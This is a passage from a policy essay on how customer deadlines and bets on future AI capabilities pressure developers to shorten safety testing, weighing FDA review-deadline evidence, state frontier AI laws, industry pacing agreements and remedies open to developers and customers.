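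The 2012 study covered 337 drugs and adjusted for the disease, the number of earlier drugs for it and the company's experience. It found odds ratios of 3.27 for new black-box warnings and 6.92 for safety withdrawals. Nardinelli, an FDA economist who had also responded to the 2008 study, then reanalysed the data with Schick and Lanthier. They corrected what they considered clear errors, added variables they thought the study should have included, and found that the relationship was "neither robust nor statistically significant".

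A drug with ambiguous trial results may take longer to review, making it more likely both to reach the deadline and to cause problems later, even if reviewers didn't hurry. So there is strong evidence that deadlines affected when the FDA approved drugs, but much weaker evidence that they harmed patients.

Carpenter and colleagues argue that a drug agency might hurry to meet a deadline because everyone can see a missed one and the agency faces the consequences quickly, whereas a bad decision may take years to be discovered. They suspect that hurrying most affects the last steps of a review, when reviewers settle the warnings and the plans for managing a drug's risks. The closest equivalents in AI are filters and access controls.

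If Congress required AI models to pass an outside review before release, developers and their customers would ask for a time limit. Some limit is reasonable, because a reviewer without one can hold up a useful product for years, and the FDA's deadlines may have done more good than harm by getting drugs to patients sooner. But Congress should probably not make the reviewer's budget depend on meeting the limit. The limit also has to leave enough time for the review. The FDA had at least six months for each drug, while some outside testers of AI models have had days.

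### What the state laws require

Three states have passed laws on frontier developers, and Amodei describes all three as transparency laws. The details in the table come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

| Law | In force from | Main duties of large developers | Can the state stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | No |
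| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours | No |
| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027 | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 | No |

New York came closest to setting a legal safety condition for release. The bill its legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor's amendments removed the ban.

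A developer that breaks its own published framework can be fined, up to $1m for a first violation in New York. Anthropic took in about $1m every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. A developer can also rewrite its framework before a release, although California requires it to publish the change and a justification.

The laws are more useful for finding out what happened. In California, an employee who saw a manager cut a test short for a large customer would have some legal protection for reporting it. From 2028, auditors in Illinois could compare a developer's release decisions with its framework, but a yearly audit will usually come after the release.

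As the earlier example showed, stricter liability could give developers more reason to do extra testing. Amodei and Mowshowitz both think that obeying AI laws should not protect a company from being sued, but that liability is not enough by itself. A company cannot pay more in damages than it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit is weakest for the worst disasters.

### A delay shared by all developers

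If every developer has to wait, a late model costs the developer much less than before, though it costs customers just as much. In the earlier example, the developer skipped three months of testing to avoid losing 50 of its 100 committed customers to a rival. If the rival must wait three months too, those customers can't get a model sooner by switching. The developer only postpones some income, so the testing is probably worthwhile. The customers still lose about $2.0m each and may complain to the government instead.

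Customers' bets also give developers more reason to break an agreement to delay. A developer that cheated and released on time would win 50 customers from a rival like this one, compared with about 31 if no customers had made bets. An agreement therefore needs a way to catch cheating. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, suggests placing outside evaluators inside each company with roughly an employee's access, as bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks. Anthropic has done this with METR, SecureBio and Accenture, according to CyberScoop, and the White House has advocated similar steps for the whole industry. Amodei adds that some kinds of coordination would be legally difficult without government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals to hold back products.

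His best-known proposal for a shared pace is a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a developer may use a much more capable new model to improve later ones. This would slow later generations of models, and if it applied to everyone, no developer would fall behind by obeying it. But like Anthropic's own shorter wait, it would not delay sales, so it would give testers no extra time before a release.

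Lifland estimates that such a wait, starting in January 2027, would delay AI able to do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These medians are very uncertain and assume the wait applies to every small improvement in a model. A delay that long would cost the imaginary committed firm between $2.3m and $3.3m, but no rival developer could offer the firm a model sooner.

The only trial so far is Anthropic's 14-day wait. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) attributes the gap between 14 and 60 days to the pressure on developers, including from investors who want new models. A company that waited 90 days on its own would also fall behind in research, so a short trial is roughly as expected without an agreement.

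Developers could also slow down together in other ways. According to CyberScoop, Amodei is open to limits on the computing power that companies use for AI research, but prefers to block training and releases until safeguards are ready, because this gives companies an incentive to build safer technology. The company that finished its safeguards first could still release first, so customers would have a rival product to turn to and a reason to hurry their own supplier. This pressure might lead developers to build better safeguards if a good outside reviewer assessed them, but it might lead developers to declare their safeguards finished too early if they judged their own.

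The employees' petition, "Pacing the Frontier", is less specific. It asks the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one becomes necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). It does not call for a stop or a pause (The Decoder, *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*), which probably helped it win support from the companies. OpenAI and Anthropic have both endorsed it (Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*). A letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026) in September went further and called on developers to immediately negotiate a pacing framework with independent verification, but no such agreement exists yet.

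Even if American companies all kept to an agreement to delay releases, their customers could switch to Chinese models. Sebastian Raschka calculates in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that on 3 December 2026 the best model with downloadable weights, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models. A three-month American delay could erase that lead. Many banks would hesitate to run a Chinese model, and Chinese developers might progress more slowly without new American models to learn from. But a customer that did switch could end up with a model whose safeguards anyone can remove.

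Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead, so China would have to take part. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* also calls for coordination with China, and Amodei notes there that the White House has agreed with China on a hotline for reporting incidents. That is still far less than a shared limit on the pace of AI development. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which includes a full draft treaty, concedes that verification could leak sensitive information and that the treaty would impose costs on industry and financial markets. Firms that had already dismissed staff would bear some of those costs and have good reason to lobby against the treaty.

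### What a developer can do alone

A developer can discourage capability bets by not promising dates or abilities for models it has not finished. Customers' executives would then have less reason to dismiss staff before a model is ready. Anthropic set a reasonable pattern for public dates when it announced that it would begin its delayed training run in January, or later if its safety work was not good enough by then. But a cautious salesperson may lose a three-year contract to a rival who enthusiastically describes next year's model.

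Contracts can also protect a safety decision. Boeing agreed to pay Southwest if a regulator required more pilot training. A developer could do the opposite and write contracts that postpone any delivery date, without compensation, if safety tests delay the model. If the developer instead covered the losses of all 100 committed customers during a three-month delay, it would pay about $200m, as much as the testing was worth to it. That is a reason to leave the losses with customers, though it may seem harsh. Customers that knew they would bear the loss would also think harder before making a bet. The contract could require an outside evaluator to confirm the reason for a delay, so that the developer couldn't blame safety for ordinary lateness.

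Such a clause would matter most if large customers began to demand release dates in return for long commitments.

Supporting older models for a long time removes another kind of deadline. If a developer announces that it will switch off an old model in June, it needs a replacement by June, whether or not the tests have gone well. Businesses could wait for Vista because Microsoft kept supporting Windows XP. OpenAI learned how attached users were to GPT-4o when it removed the model from ChatGPT at the launch of GPT-5 in August 2025, then brought it back for paying users within days. However, old models take up scarce computing capacity and may have weaker safeguards. Keeping them available also does little to help a firm that is waiting for a capability the old model lacks.

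Staged release has the best record of these measures, thanks to Mythos and GPT-5.6, but its success depends heavily on which customers get the model first. A firm that has dismissed its support staff needs the new model most but is a poor early user, because it has few people left to notice errors and cannot easily stop using the model. A developer that wants to learn from a staged release should start with customers that could stop using the model the next day.

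Finally, a developer can keep the people who judge a model's safety away from the people who sell it. Anthropic and OpenAI both have internal reviewers, but so did Boeing, where managers and colleagues passed the pressure on to them. It would help if reviewers reported to the board and their bonuses did not depend on launches or revenue. Separation still can't be complete at a company that pays its staff partly in shares, because reviewers who own shares have a stake in its sales.

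The point at which reviewers learn about customers' deadlines may matter as much as whom they report to. Before anyone told them what a delay would cost or which customers were waiting, reviewers could write down their estimate of how much risk more testing would remove. If they later revised the estimate, they would have to explain why, and an evaluator working inside the company could read both versions.

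More staff can also shorten the tests without weakening them. Anthropic has moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and is moving more than 100 others, according to Nolan. Amodei said the delay in training helped the company make these moves and find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. That number is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the issues were, but it suggests a developer can make good use of a few extra weeks.

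### What a customer can do

The simplest remedy is for a firm to keep the people it still needs. The support department of 100, whose current model can do the work of 30, would not depend on the next model if it dismissed 30 people instead of 50. Keeping the other 20 would cost $1.2m a year, at $60,000 each. If the better model arrives on time, much of that money will have paid only for protection against a delay. In the meantime, the 20 can handle the hard cases, check the current model's answers and take over some of its work if it fails.

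Governments could make bets on future AI capabilities less attractive by offering tax incentives to employers that retain staff, which Amodei proposes mainly to slow job losses. He writes that Anthropic tries to help customers do more with their existing workforce instead of only cutting costs. If its sales staff do this, they will also have fewer customers desperate for a release later.

A firm that wants to reorganise early can take reversible steps, such as starting with one department, keeping the old software running and offering staff temporary transfers. In the earlier example, the firm did best to keep waiting until its confidence in the next model fell below 20%. If undoing the reorganisation and repeating it later cost only $1m each, the firm should go back once its confidence fell below 43%. It would then stop losing money on the reorganised department and have less reason to press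 the developer.

A second supplier protects the customer but can increase the pressure on the developer to release. Suppose a three-month delay would cost a firm $2m and switching supplier would cost $3m. The firm stays and bears the loss. If it already has a contract and a security review in place with a second developer, switching might cost only $1m. The firm then saves $1m by leaving as soon as the second developer has an equally good model, and the first developer loses a customer worth $5m in future profit.

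If all 100 committed customers had a second supplier, and their switching costs fell from a range of zero to $4m to a range of zero to $2m, nearly all of them would leave during the delay, instead of 50. The developer's loss would double to $500m, two and a half times the $200m benefit of more testing. Most large companies already use several suppliers, so developers probably feel some of this pressure now. But a second supplier can also make developers more cautious, because a customer that can leave easily may do so after a safety failure.

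Much of the conflict would go away if an outside body had to approve releases or if developers delayed together, since the second supplier could not win customers by testing less. Without either arrangement, a customer could keep its second supplier for breakdowns and shutdowns, and agree not to switch because of a delay that an outside evaluator had confirmed was for safety. But the customer would give up the $1m it could have saved by switching, and most of the benefit would go to people who are not the developer's customers.
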